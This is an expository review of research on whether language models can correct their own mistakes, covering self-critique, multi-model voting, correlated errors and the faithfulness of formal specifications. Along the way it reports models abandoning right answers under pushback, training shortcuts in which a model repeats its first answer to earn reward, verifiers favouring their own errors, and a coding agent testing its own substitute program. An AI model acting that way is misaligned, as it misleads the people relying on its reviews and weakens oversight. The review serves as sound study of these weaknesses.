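The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 100 or 200 questions, so the smaller differences could be noise, but all of them are drops in accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy, and rewording the feedback prompt reduced the loss but did not produce a gain.

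Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps especially on multiple-choice questions, because the model can pick another option. Without that information, the same questions showed the largest drop in accuracy in the table. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them.

In one of their examples, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation and changed the answer to a wrong one.

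Huang and colleagues also objected that self-correction uses several responses per question, so a fair comparison should allow the same number of responses without self-correction. They tested a version in which three copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, this method reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

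The other objection is that the first prompt can leave out requirements that the feedback prompt states. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of them. The share of concepts included rose from 44% to 67% after feedback. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first attempt included 81.8% of the concepts, and a round of *Self-Refine* then lowered that to 75.1%.

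### Four outcomes of a second attempt

A second attempt can turn a wrong answer right, turn a right answer wrong, leave a right answer right or leave a wrong answer wrong. As with the repairs and breakages in the CTRL experiments, only the first two change accuracy:

final accuracy = starting accuracy + (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

where each term is a percentage of all questions. Suppose the model starts with accuracy a, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by

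(1 − a)·r − a·s

A model that is usually right has far more right answers than wrong ones, so revising its answers can lower its accuracy even if it is much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions, then challenged each answer with a short phrase such as "Are you sure?". The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. GPT-4 was more likely to change a wrong answer (30.3%) than a right one (10.4%), but about 88% of its initial answers were right. For every 100 questions, it therefore changed about 9 right answers and fewer than 4 wrong ones. Even if it had corrected all of those wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen by more than 5 points, and the measured drop was 6.4 points.

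The drop in scores depended on the wording of the challenge. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered the models' scores by 7 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 23. Neither phrase contains any information about the question. Some of the damage in self-correction tests may therefore come from deference, because a request to find mistakes implies that there are some.

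### Finding the error is harder than fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each. In one solution, the model left one of four words out of an intermediate ordering but still gave the right final answer. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

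The models did much worse. The best result came from GPT-4, which named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in 52.9% of cases when it judged each step separately. But step-by-step checking also made models more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none, presumably because every extra judgement is another chance for a false alarm.

Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 which step contained the mistake. The model generated a different step in its place and continued from there. This repaired 18–44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and spoiled 0–11% of the right ones. Starting again from a random step repaired only 5–22% and spoiled 7–16%, so knowing the location of the mistake helped.

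Even this can lower accuracy when the model is nearly always right. For a task that requires tracking swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the same repair and spoiling rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The spoiling rates are rough estimates, though, because most tasks had only 45 right answers to spoil.

A separate error-finder might supply the location of the mistake when it isn't already known, and Tyen and colleagues estimate that it would need to be right about 60–70% of the time for this to work. For each of the five tasks, they trained a much smaller model on the other four and tested it on the one left out. It located mistakes better than PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its highest score on any task was only 38%.

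### Puzzles with a perfect checker

Self-criticism looks worst when compared with a checker that makes no mistakes. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared the two on problems that a short program can check. In Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. In Blocksworld, the player must find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

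GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in a separate query. If it found a fault, it tried again, given the history of attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program checked the solutions instead. The table's last column shows how often GPT-4 rejected correct solutions, which the paper calls the false negative rate.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says right or wrong | Program checks up to 15 fresh attempts | GPT-4's false-alarm rate |
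|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 problems at the first attempt but ended with only 2 correct, because it rejected nearly every correct colouring. Its criticisms cited nonexistent connections between points. ChatGPT makes the opposite error with its own maths, approving it too readily, so leniency doesn't explain the failures in general.

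Blocksworld is the exception. GPT-4 had its lowest false-alarm rate there, and self-criticism raised its success rate from 40% to 55%.

People could use the checking program in practice because, unlike the answer keys that Huang and colleagues objected to, it doesn't need a solution in advance. But its detailed criticism added surprisingly little. A full list of errors helped more than a bare "wrong" in Blocksworld (83% against 60%), but slightly less in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. The fresh attempts, made without feedback, did about as well as those with right-or-wrong feedback. In most of these tests, the program helped mainly by identifying correct solutions.

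### When self-correction works

By 2024, published results on self-correction seemed to conflict. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed them in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and traced much of the conflict to how researchers set up their experiments. Several successes depended on known correct answers, and others started from weak first attempts. In *Self-Refine*, for example, some prompts for the first attempt included worked examples with the wrong labels, while the feedback prompts were sound.

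Once they set these cases aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. They identify three situations in which self-correction does work:

- Reliable outside feedback is available, for instance from running a program.
- The model has trained for it, usually on a large amount of data. Several of the successful projects used more than 100,000 examples of feedback.
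- Checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately.

The third condition applies to fewer tasks than people often assume. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that, for the models of the time, recognising a mistake was easier than avoiding it only on certain tasks. For example, a model reviewing its own formal specification can use a tool to check the grammar, but judging the meaning may be as hard as writing it was.

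### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of revision in competition maths and found that the model mostly learned to leave its answers alone. Their method, SCoRe, worked better. The table's last two columns are percentages of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
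|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitate the model's successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| … plus examples of keeping a right answer | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitate wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| … plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

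Training a model to imitate examples of correction fails for two reasons. First, the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and a model that learns to fix those gets worse at fixing the new ones it makes afterward. Second, the model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the second problem too, because this strategy earns as much reward on the training questions as real correction does.

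SCoRe trains a model with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the original model's, so the model can increase its reward only by revising. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness between them, which heavily penalizes turning a right answer wrong.

Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Before training, the model did this to 30% of its right answers and corrected about 10% of its wrong ones. After training, those rates were about 2% and 14.5%. A model trained only to give good first answers didn't learn to keep its right answers, and its accuracy still fell from 61.8% to 59.4% on the second attempt.

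The SCoRe results also partly address the objection about compute. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half the budget for first attempts and half for revising them raised it by 10.5 points.

*ReCrit*, a later paper by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), rewards the four outcomes directly. A model gets 1 point for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The penalty for staying wrong is small because the question may be too hard, and a larger penalty might encourage the model to change answers blindly. During training, the model receives randomly chosen comments that attack its answer, support it or neutrally ask for a check. Since the tone is unrelated to whether the answer is right, the model has to re-examine the science.

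On three sets of science questions, average accuracy after such a comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. Not all of this gain comes from better self-correction, because the full system also uses a second trained model to decide the final answer.

Training can also target the judging itself. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes small models that learned to check their own solutions. They got better at solving problems and catching errors as they reasoned, and could also judge other models' solutions. DeepSeekMath-V2, which revises its proofs until they pass its own checks, also relies on this kind of training.

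### Newer models do better on checkable problems

Newer models often do better after reviewing their own answers, even without special training. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, counting two versions of Gemini Pro as one, on a logic task, hard reasoning questions and word games. Scores fell in only 4 of the 35 combinations of model and test, although many of the gains were too small to be statistically significant.

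The largest gains came on the logic task, SAT, where self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average. The model receives a list of conditions such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true" and must choose true or false for every variable so that all the conditions hold. Finding such a choice can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

The next table shows some of the results as percentages of all questions. BIG-Bench Extra Hard collects difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The rows for both cover only multiple-choice questions.

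| Model and test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stayed right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.90% | 0.00% | 75.60% | 6.40% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.50% | 2.10% | 32.50% | 32.90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 12.75% | 13.25% | 21.75% | 52.25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 4.00% | 2.93% | 81.07% | 12.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.00% | 8.50% | 5.00% | 71.50% |

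Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 35.00% of the questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard correctly. When it tried to correct itself, it kept the right answer on 21.75% of the questions, changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%, and changed a wrong answer to a right one on 12.75%. Its accuracy fell only half a point, to 34.50%, even though it had spoiled 38% of its right answers and fixed about 20% of its wrong ones. On SAT, the same model spoiled none of its right answers.

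No model changed more than 2.1% of all its SAT answers from right to wrong. On the harder reasoning sets, the figure reached 13.25%. Stav and colleagues think the difference arises because SAT answers are easy to check, though SAT is only one task. They also had two models rate how easy it is to check answers to 23 kinds of question in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10 points on counting objects and fell by 4 on recommending films.

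Some of the gains may come from answering afresh rather than from finding mistakes. DeepSeek's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it abandoned well over half of the answers it had got right. A model that is wrong 86.5% of the time has few correct answers to lose by starting over. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score dropped.

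The older objections still partly apply. On SAT, only the second prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure this prompt added no new facts about the problem, but a first attempt with the same instruction might have done better. They also didn't compare self-correction with a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

### Have reasoning models already done the checking?

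Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, often checking and revising as they go. Kamoi and colleagues mention OpenAI's o1 from 2024, which learned to recognise its own mistakes through reinforcement learning. If a model has already corrected what it can, a separate round of self-correction should add little. Stav and colleagues give this as one possible reason for Gemini Pro's small gains, and another is that it had fewer errors left to fix.

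Their figures don't show which explanation is right. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini 3 Pro repaired 25% of its remaining wrong answers, a larger share than three of the four weaker models did. Its gain there was small because it had made few mistakes. On the open-answer part it repaired only 9%, against 14–24% for the others, which fits the idea that it had already caught its easier mistakes.

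Checking during reasoning doesn't catch every error. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) examined how reasoning models worked through Japanese riddles. In 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers and 39% of Grok 4's, the model came up with the right answer but failed to settle on it.

Agents that can run commands have a further advantage, because they can test their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten such agents checked a finished solution 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected. Detection was also a weak point in Tyen and colleagues' study, but these agents had trouble with repair as well, perhaps because an error in a command-line task is harder to fix than one bad step in sorting a list of words.

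### Are a model's own errors harder for it to see?

If a model misunderstands something when it writes an answer, it may misunderstand it again when it checks the answer. A verifier can also accept its own errors because it accepts nearly everything, so a fair test has to compare how often it accepts its own errors with how often it accepts those of other models.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) makes this comparison for questions about medical images. It adjusts for some verifiers being more lenient in general and some models' errors being more convincing to all verifiers. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a verifier that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between about 37% and 68% of its own.

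The evidence from maths is more mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and each other's solutions to difficult problems. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also had more trouble with Gemini's solutions than with its own, so Gemini's errors may just have been hard to spot. All three models found Claude's errors easiest to spot, and Claude was the weakest at maths. Using a different model as the reviewer may therefore help, but if that model is weaker, its lack of skill could outweigh the benefit of its independence.

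## Does a second model, a vote or a tool make criticism more reliable?

A second model usually finds some flaws that the first one missed, but it also adds false alarms. Leading models often make the same mistakes, so a second model finds fewer new flaws, and a vote helps less, than if their mistakes were independent. Where a test is possible, running it gives better evidence, although tests can also be wrong.

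### What independence would buy

Suppose a critic catches 55% of flawed items in one pass. If every further pass has the same chance of catching each flawed item, regardless of what earlier passes caught, two passes miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, and eight miss 0.45⁸, or about 0.17%. A mediocre critic would then catch nearly every flawed item by reading the work eight times.

The calculation underestimates how many flaws are missed when some are harder to see than others. Suppose the critic catches half of the flaws 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. It still catches 55% on average, but eight passes miss about 8.4% of all flaws, fifty times as many as if each flaw had a 55% chance of being caught on every pass. If the critic always catches the same 55% of flaws and never catches the rest, eight passes miss 45%, as one pass does.

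Real models are much closer to the second and third cases. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines how often repeated answers from one model settle on the same wrong option. In three of four tests on graduate-level science questions, this happened between 42% and 60% of the time, while a calculation that treated all questions as equally hard predicted at most 0.6%.

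False alarms also add up if someone acts on every reported flaw. A critic that wrongly rejects 10% of correct items in one pass would reject 57% of them at least once in eight independent passes. Fewer correct items are rejected when the passes repeat the same errors, because eight false alarms about one item still reject only that item. This is why Kong and colleagues' proof verifier lost so few valid proofs when all eight passes had to accept.

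For two different critics, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept. In terms of missed flaws, it is

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, independent critics (ρ = 0) both miss 0.5% of flaws. If the first critic misses everything the second one misses, the figure is 5%, and the second critic's work is the only part that counts. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%, five times the independent figure.

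### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

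A common way to express the cost is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may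 be reasonable readings.

The newest models also seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A panel of eleven that mixed leading and much weaker models was worth 3.8 independent votes. But its majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models, at 91.5% against 93.3%, because a weak judge's errors can lower the panel's accuracy even when no other judge shares them. On a second set of questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better.

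Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On coding problems, the share that every model failed was 7.9%. A vote can't select a correct answer that no model gave, so these shares limit how accurate voting can be. The mathematics figure rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

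A majority vote may not produce the right answer even when some of the models have it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether agents' work met written requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, but these low overlaps don't show that the errors were independent. If two critics are each wrong on 10% of items, independent errors would overlap by about 5%, and an overlap of 20% would mean a correlation of about 0.26. GPT-5.4 was also stricter than the other two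 on the coding tasks. A strict critic's errors fall mostly on good work and a lenient critic's mostly on bad work, so the two sets can't overlap much.

Choosing critics from different families had little effect on how often both accepted the same false claim in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. They tested 15 open models, mostly using a simple classifier to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models' accuracy mattered about as much as their similarity.

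In a study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit when the critic came from a different family than the model that wrote the answer. Models that were good at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. This is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' result, because they had both models judge claims that neither had written, whereas a critic in Lu and colleagues' study might be judging a mistake it would have made itself. The evidence is therefore stronger for not letting a model check its own work than for expecting two outside critics to catch the flaws the other misses.

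### Review by a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them, either in the same conversation or in a new one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed them, with and without the original instructions, bringing the total to 900 reviews.

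For single reviews, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 32.3 for GPT-5.4, 28.6 for Claude in a new conversation, and 24.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude scored lowest, at 21.7, when asked to look again in the same conversation. This was the only arrangement that differed significantly from Claude in a new conversation, so GPT-5.4's higher score could be chance.

The benefit appeared when Song combined two reviews. Together, a review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well, finding 76 of 145 errors compared with the mixed pair's 82 on the 29 items where every review had worked. That difference could be chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude on this material.

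The mixed pair also found fewer errors than two independent reviewers would have. Claude had found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 had found 64, so independent reviewers would have found about 96 between them. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

These figures are rough. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs, and the main comparison uses the first. Software matched comments to planted errors, partly by comparing their words with a Korean answer key, but many of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English. When Song repeated the comparison on published results from older models, reviews by two different models found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

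A different model also has different gaps in its knowledge. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models (9.4%) to such gaps. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer said that a tool or feature in the text didn't exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. The classification came from a keyword search that nobody checked by hand, so 9.4% is an estimate.

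Reading only the findings that the reviewers from other companies labelled "major" or "critical" would raise precision from about 28% to 33%, but it would discard nearly a third of the correct findings. The reviewers gave those labels to 70.0% of their correct findings and 54.7% of their false alarms. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that nobody planted, which would make the true precision higher than these figures.

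### Pooling every reported flaw

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* measures the benefits and drawbacks of having a model read the same program repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs, of which 110 passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Their defects are the harder ones, since the visible tests had already caught the easier ones. GPT-5.6 Terra then read each of these programs, along with 150 correct ones, eight separate times. A program counted as flagged if the model reported a problem serious enough to block it in any of the eight readings.

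The last column of the table gives the share of flagged programs that would be defective if the measured rates applied to the 110 defective and 910 correct programs that Haiku wrote.

| Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Flagged programs that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 22% |
| Eight | 30.0% | 16.0% | 18% |
| Eight, with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 17% |
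| Twenty, pooled from three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 14% |

Eight independent readings would have flagged about 60% of the defective programs and 31% of the correct ones, so both rates rose only about half as much as independence would predict. Pooling three models found more defects than eight readings by one model, but it more than doubled the false alarms. Changing what the critic looks for can find more defects than adding critics. When told to "find what the visible tests do not cover", the critic found more defects than the pool did, at about the same false-alarm rate.

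The study found no fixed ceiling on the detection rate. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, more than the author's preset threshold for calling the curve flat. The number of readings, the model, the instructions and the rule for what counts as serious all affected the rate. The paper concludes that a detection rate means little in another setting or without its false-alarm rate.

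More readings can't help much when the text doesn't contain the answer. Twenty readings left 57 of the defective programs unflagged. Two models judged afterwards that, for 44 of these, the written requirement didn't specify what the program should do on the inputs it failed. One of the two models had also served as a critic.

On larger codebases, *PROBE* (2026) shows that pooling repeated runs can reduce either missed bugs or false alarms, and a user has to choose which. Keeping every finding from repeated runs of Muse Spark 1.3 raised detection to 26.7% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Keeping only the findings that all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna reported raised precision to 10.5%. Each figure beat the best single run. *PROBE* counts only bugs that maintainers fixed, so reporting a real bug they never fixed lowers the measured precision.

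Adding a second model can lower the overall score. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), F1 fell when another model's code review findings were added to Claude Haiku 4.5's, because the second model found mostly the same bugs and added its own false alarms. None of the five models found anything in 19 of the 150 code changes.

### More than 80 agents and one wrong assumption

In the clearest case of false agreement, ten of Agarwal's reviewing agents, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, confirmed a nonexistent OpenSSL flaw. More than 80 agents took part in that early search, some of them with instructions to refute its findings, and they endorsed the flaw unanimously.

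All the agents had relied on an assumption that holds for ordinary messages but fails for the altered messages an attack would need. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled the software and ran three test cases. The program responded identically in the two cases that an attacker would have to tell apart, so the attack would not work.

Agarwal then required a practical test before reporting any security finding. Critics from another model family also reviewed the findings that had survived. This second review was useful but did only a small part of the filtering. It eliminated about five more findings, roughly 3% of all rejected candidates, and found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first family had approved.

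The agents were also wrong when they unanimously rejected a real vulnerability that had seemed to require an impractically large input. The finding was kept only because Agarwal overrode them and assigned another agent to look for a smaller input, which it found.

Over 31 days and seven targets, the work produced at least 36 accepted or filed results, four of them catalogued vulnerabilities, for about $250 in subscription fees. That is a good yield for one person working in spare time, but it is weak evidence for the method, because Agarwal chose the targets, overruled the agents, changed the procedure along the way and never tested its parts separately. We also can't tell from the record how many real flaws the agents rejected.

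Models that agree unanimously are sometimes right. All twelve models in Mahmud's hardware study rejected a module labelled correct, and the label was wrong. *Pramana* (2026) describes something similar in code, where some of a panel's apparent false alarms were real defects that the benchmark's tests had missed. In both cases, as with OpenSSL, finding out whether the models were right required a check against something other than their opinions.

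### When a test beats another opinion

Running a test helps most when the disputed claim predicts something observable, such as two different responses from a program. The models may all share a wrong belief about what the program does, but that belief doesn't affect the program's output.

The test still has to check for the right kind of fault. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also covers 74 scientific reports, each with a planted fault. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the log disagreed, and a simple program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three places, and the program flagged none. A model reading the reports flagged 23 of those 25, mostly by working out the result from the code. Rerunning the code and comparing its output with the report caught 70 of the 74 faults. The four it missed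 were in results so close to zero that the comparison treated the change as rounding.

A tool and a model seem to complement each other better than two models do. On 140 faulty data tables in the same study, a program that applied the documented rules flagged 92 and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if the two checks were independent. The program applied its rules consistently. The model caught errors that no rule covered, such as an average that was impossible given the range of values, but missed every table with duplicated rows.

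Tests that models write also need checking. The same paper describes an attempt to screen out wrong tests by generating more tests and counting a failure only if the program also failed most of the extra tests. This reduced the share of failures that came from wrong tests only from 13% to about 12%. One of Agarwal's tests appeared to confirm a leak in a library but had detected its own calculation. Farrag's coding agent ran plenty of code, but it nearly always ran its own replacement for the program under review instead of the program itself.

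Some questions can't be settled by running a test. Agarwal's agents also reviewed the written standard for the C++ programming language, where the question is whether the text says what its committee intended. As a partial substitute for a test, the agents sent 587 small programs to several compilers and looked for disagreements. A disagreement suggests that somebody has misread the standard or that the standard is unclear, but people still have to decide which. Agarwal validated findings about the standard by either a compiler disagreement or the committee's acceptance.

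A claimed proof of an open mathematical problem can't be compared with a known answer, and software can check it only if someone translates it into a formal language. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that searches for such proofs and keeps its critics' comments in memory to guide later attempts. Without an outside check, a mistaken criticism can mislead all the attempts that follow. The system also required unanimous approval and treated a check that failed to run as a rejection, so one technical failure was enough to reject a proof.

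Formal models can fail silently in a similar way. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), three language models translated puzzles into constraints for a solver, and all three failed on several of the same problems. When a language model left out a constraint, the solver still reported success, because it had correctly solved the incomplete problem it was given.

Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. After correcting for the models' general tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that pairs of models had jointly accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset.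 In the remaining cases, at least one of the two models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the method could not distinguish its answers from correct ones.

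## How well do critics judge formal specifications?

Critics flag most wrong specifications, but in the largest test they also flagged most of the correct ones. When two Claude models reviewed their own translations of logic problems, they reported a problem in every wrong translation and in 90.6% of the correct ones. Another model did much better at judging whether theorems written in Lean matched their informal originals, although about half of its objections on a harder set were wrong. This is hard partly because no software can settle whether a specification is faithful, meaning that it matches what a person meant in ordinary language, so somebody has to compare the two.

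### A specification that runs but is wrong

Suppose a van can carry 10 kg, and the task is to load the most valuable combination of three packages. Package A weighs 6 kg and is worth £60, B weighs 4 kg and is worth £50, and C weighs 5 kg and is worth £40. A and B contain chemicals that react with each other, so they can't travel together. A language model translates this for a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution that meets a list of conditions:

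maximise 60a + 50b + 40c, subject to 6a + 4b + 5c ≤ 10

Each letter is 1 if the van carries that package and 0 if it doesn't. The solver picks A and B, worth £110, and correctly reports that no better solution exists. But the language model left out the rule about the chemicals, a + b ≤ 1. With that rule, the best load is B and C, worth £90.

This is a silent error, because the solver can't detect that a rule is missing. The answer may not reveal the error either. If A weighed 7 kg, A and B would be too heavy to travel together anyway, and the solver would select B and C with or without the missing rule. The specification would pass a test on those packages but fail on others.

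Errors like this are common. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had four models translate written problems into formal languages for logic, constraints and planning (finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal). They counted how many of the wrong first attempts still ran for two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

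| Type of problem | Specifications | Wrong | Wrong but ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 5,020 | 1,088 | 957 (88%) |
| Constraints | 346 | 220 | 86 (39%) |
| Planning | 600 | 187 | 187 (100%) |

Faulty test questions caused 116 of the 187 planning failures, but the other 71 ran without complaint too.

Lean statements have the same problem. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used an agent they built on GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Of the translations, 198 compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those 198 (27%) differed in meaning from the originals.

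Compiler feedback made silent errors more common. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and two model judges rejected 9 of them as unfaithful. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The feedback also raised the number of faithful statements from 45 to 127, but a model that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can easily change its meaning.

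The gap looks even wider in graduate algebra. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex agent on 1,966 exercises. At least part of its output compiled for 95.5% of them, but Claude Opus 4.7 rated only 51.2% of the agent's files fully faithful. The researchers hadn't calibrated those ratings against experts, so they use them only to compare systems. At least two people checked every statement in the dataset they released, which took more time than any other part of the project.

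### Self-review of specifications

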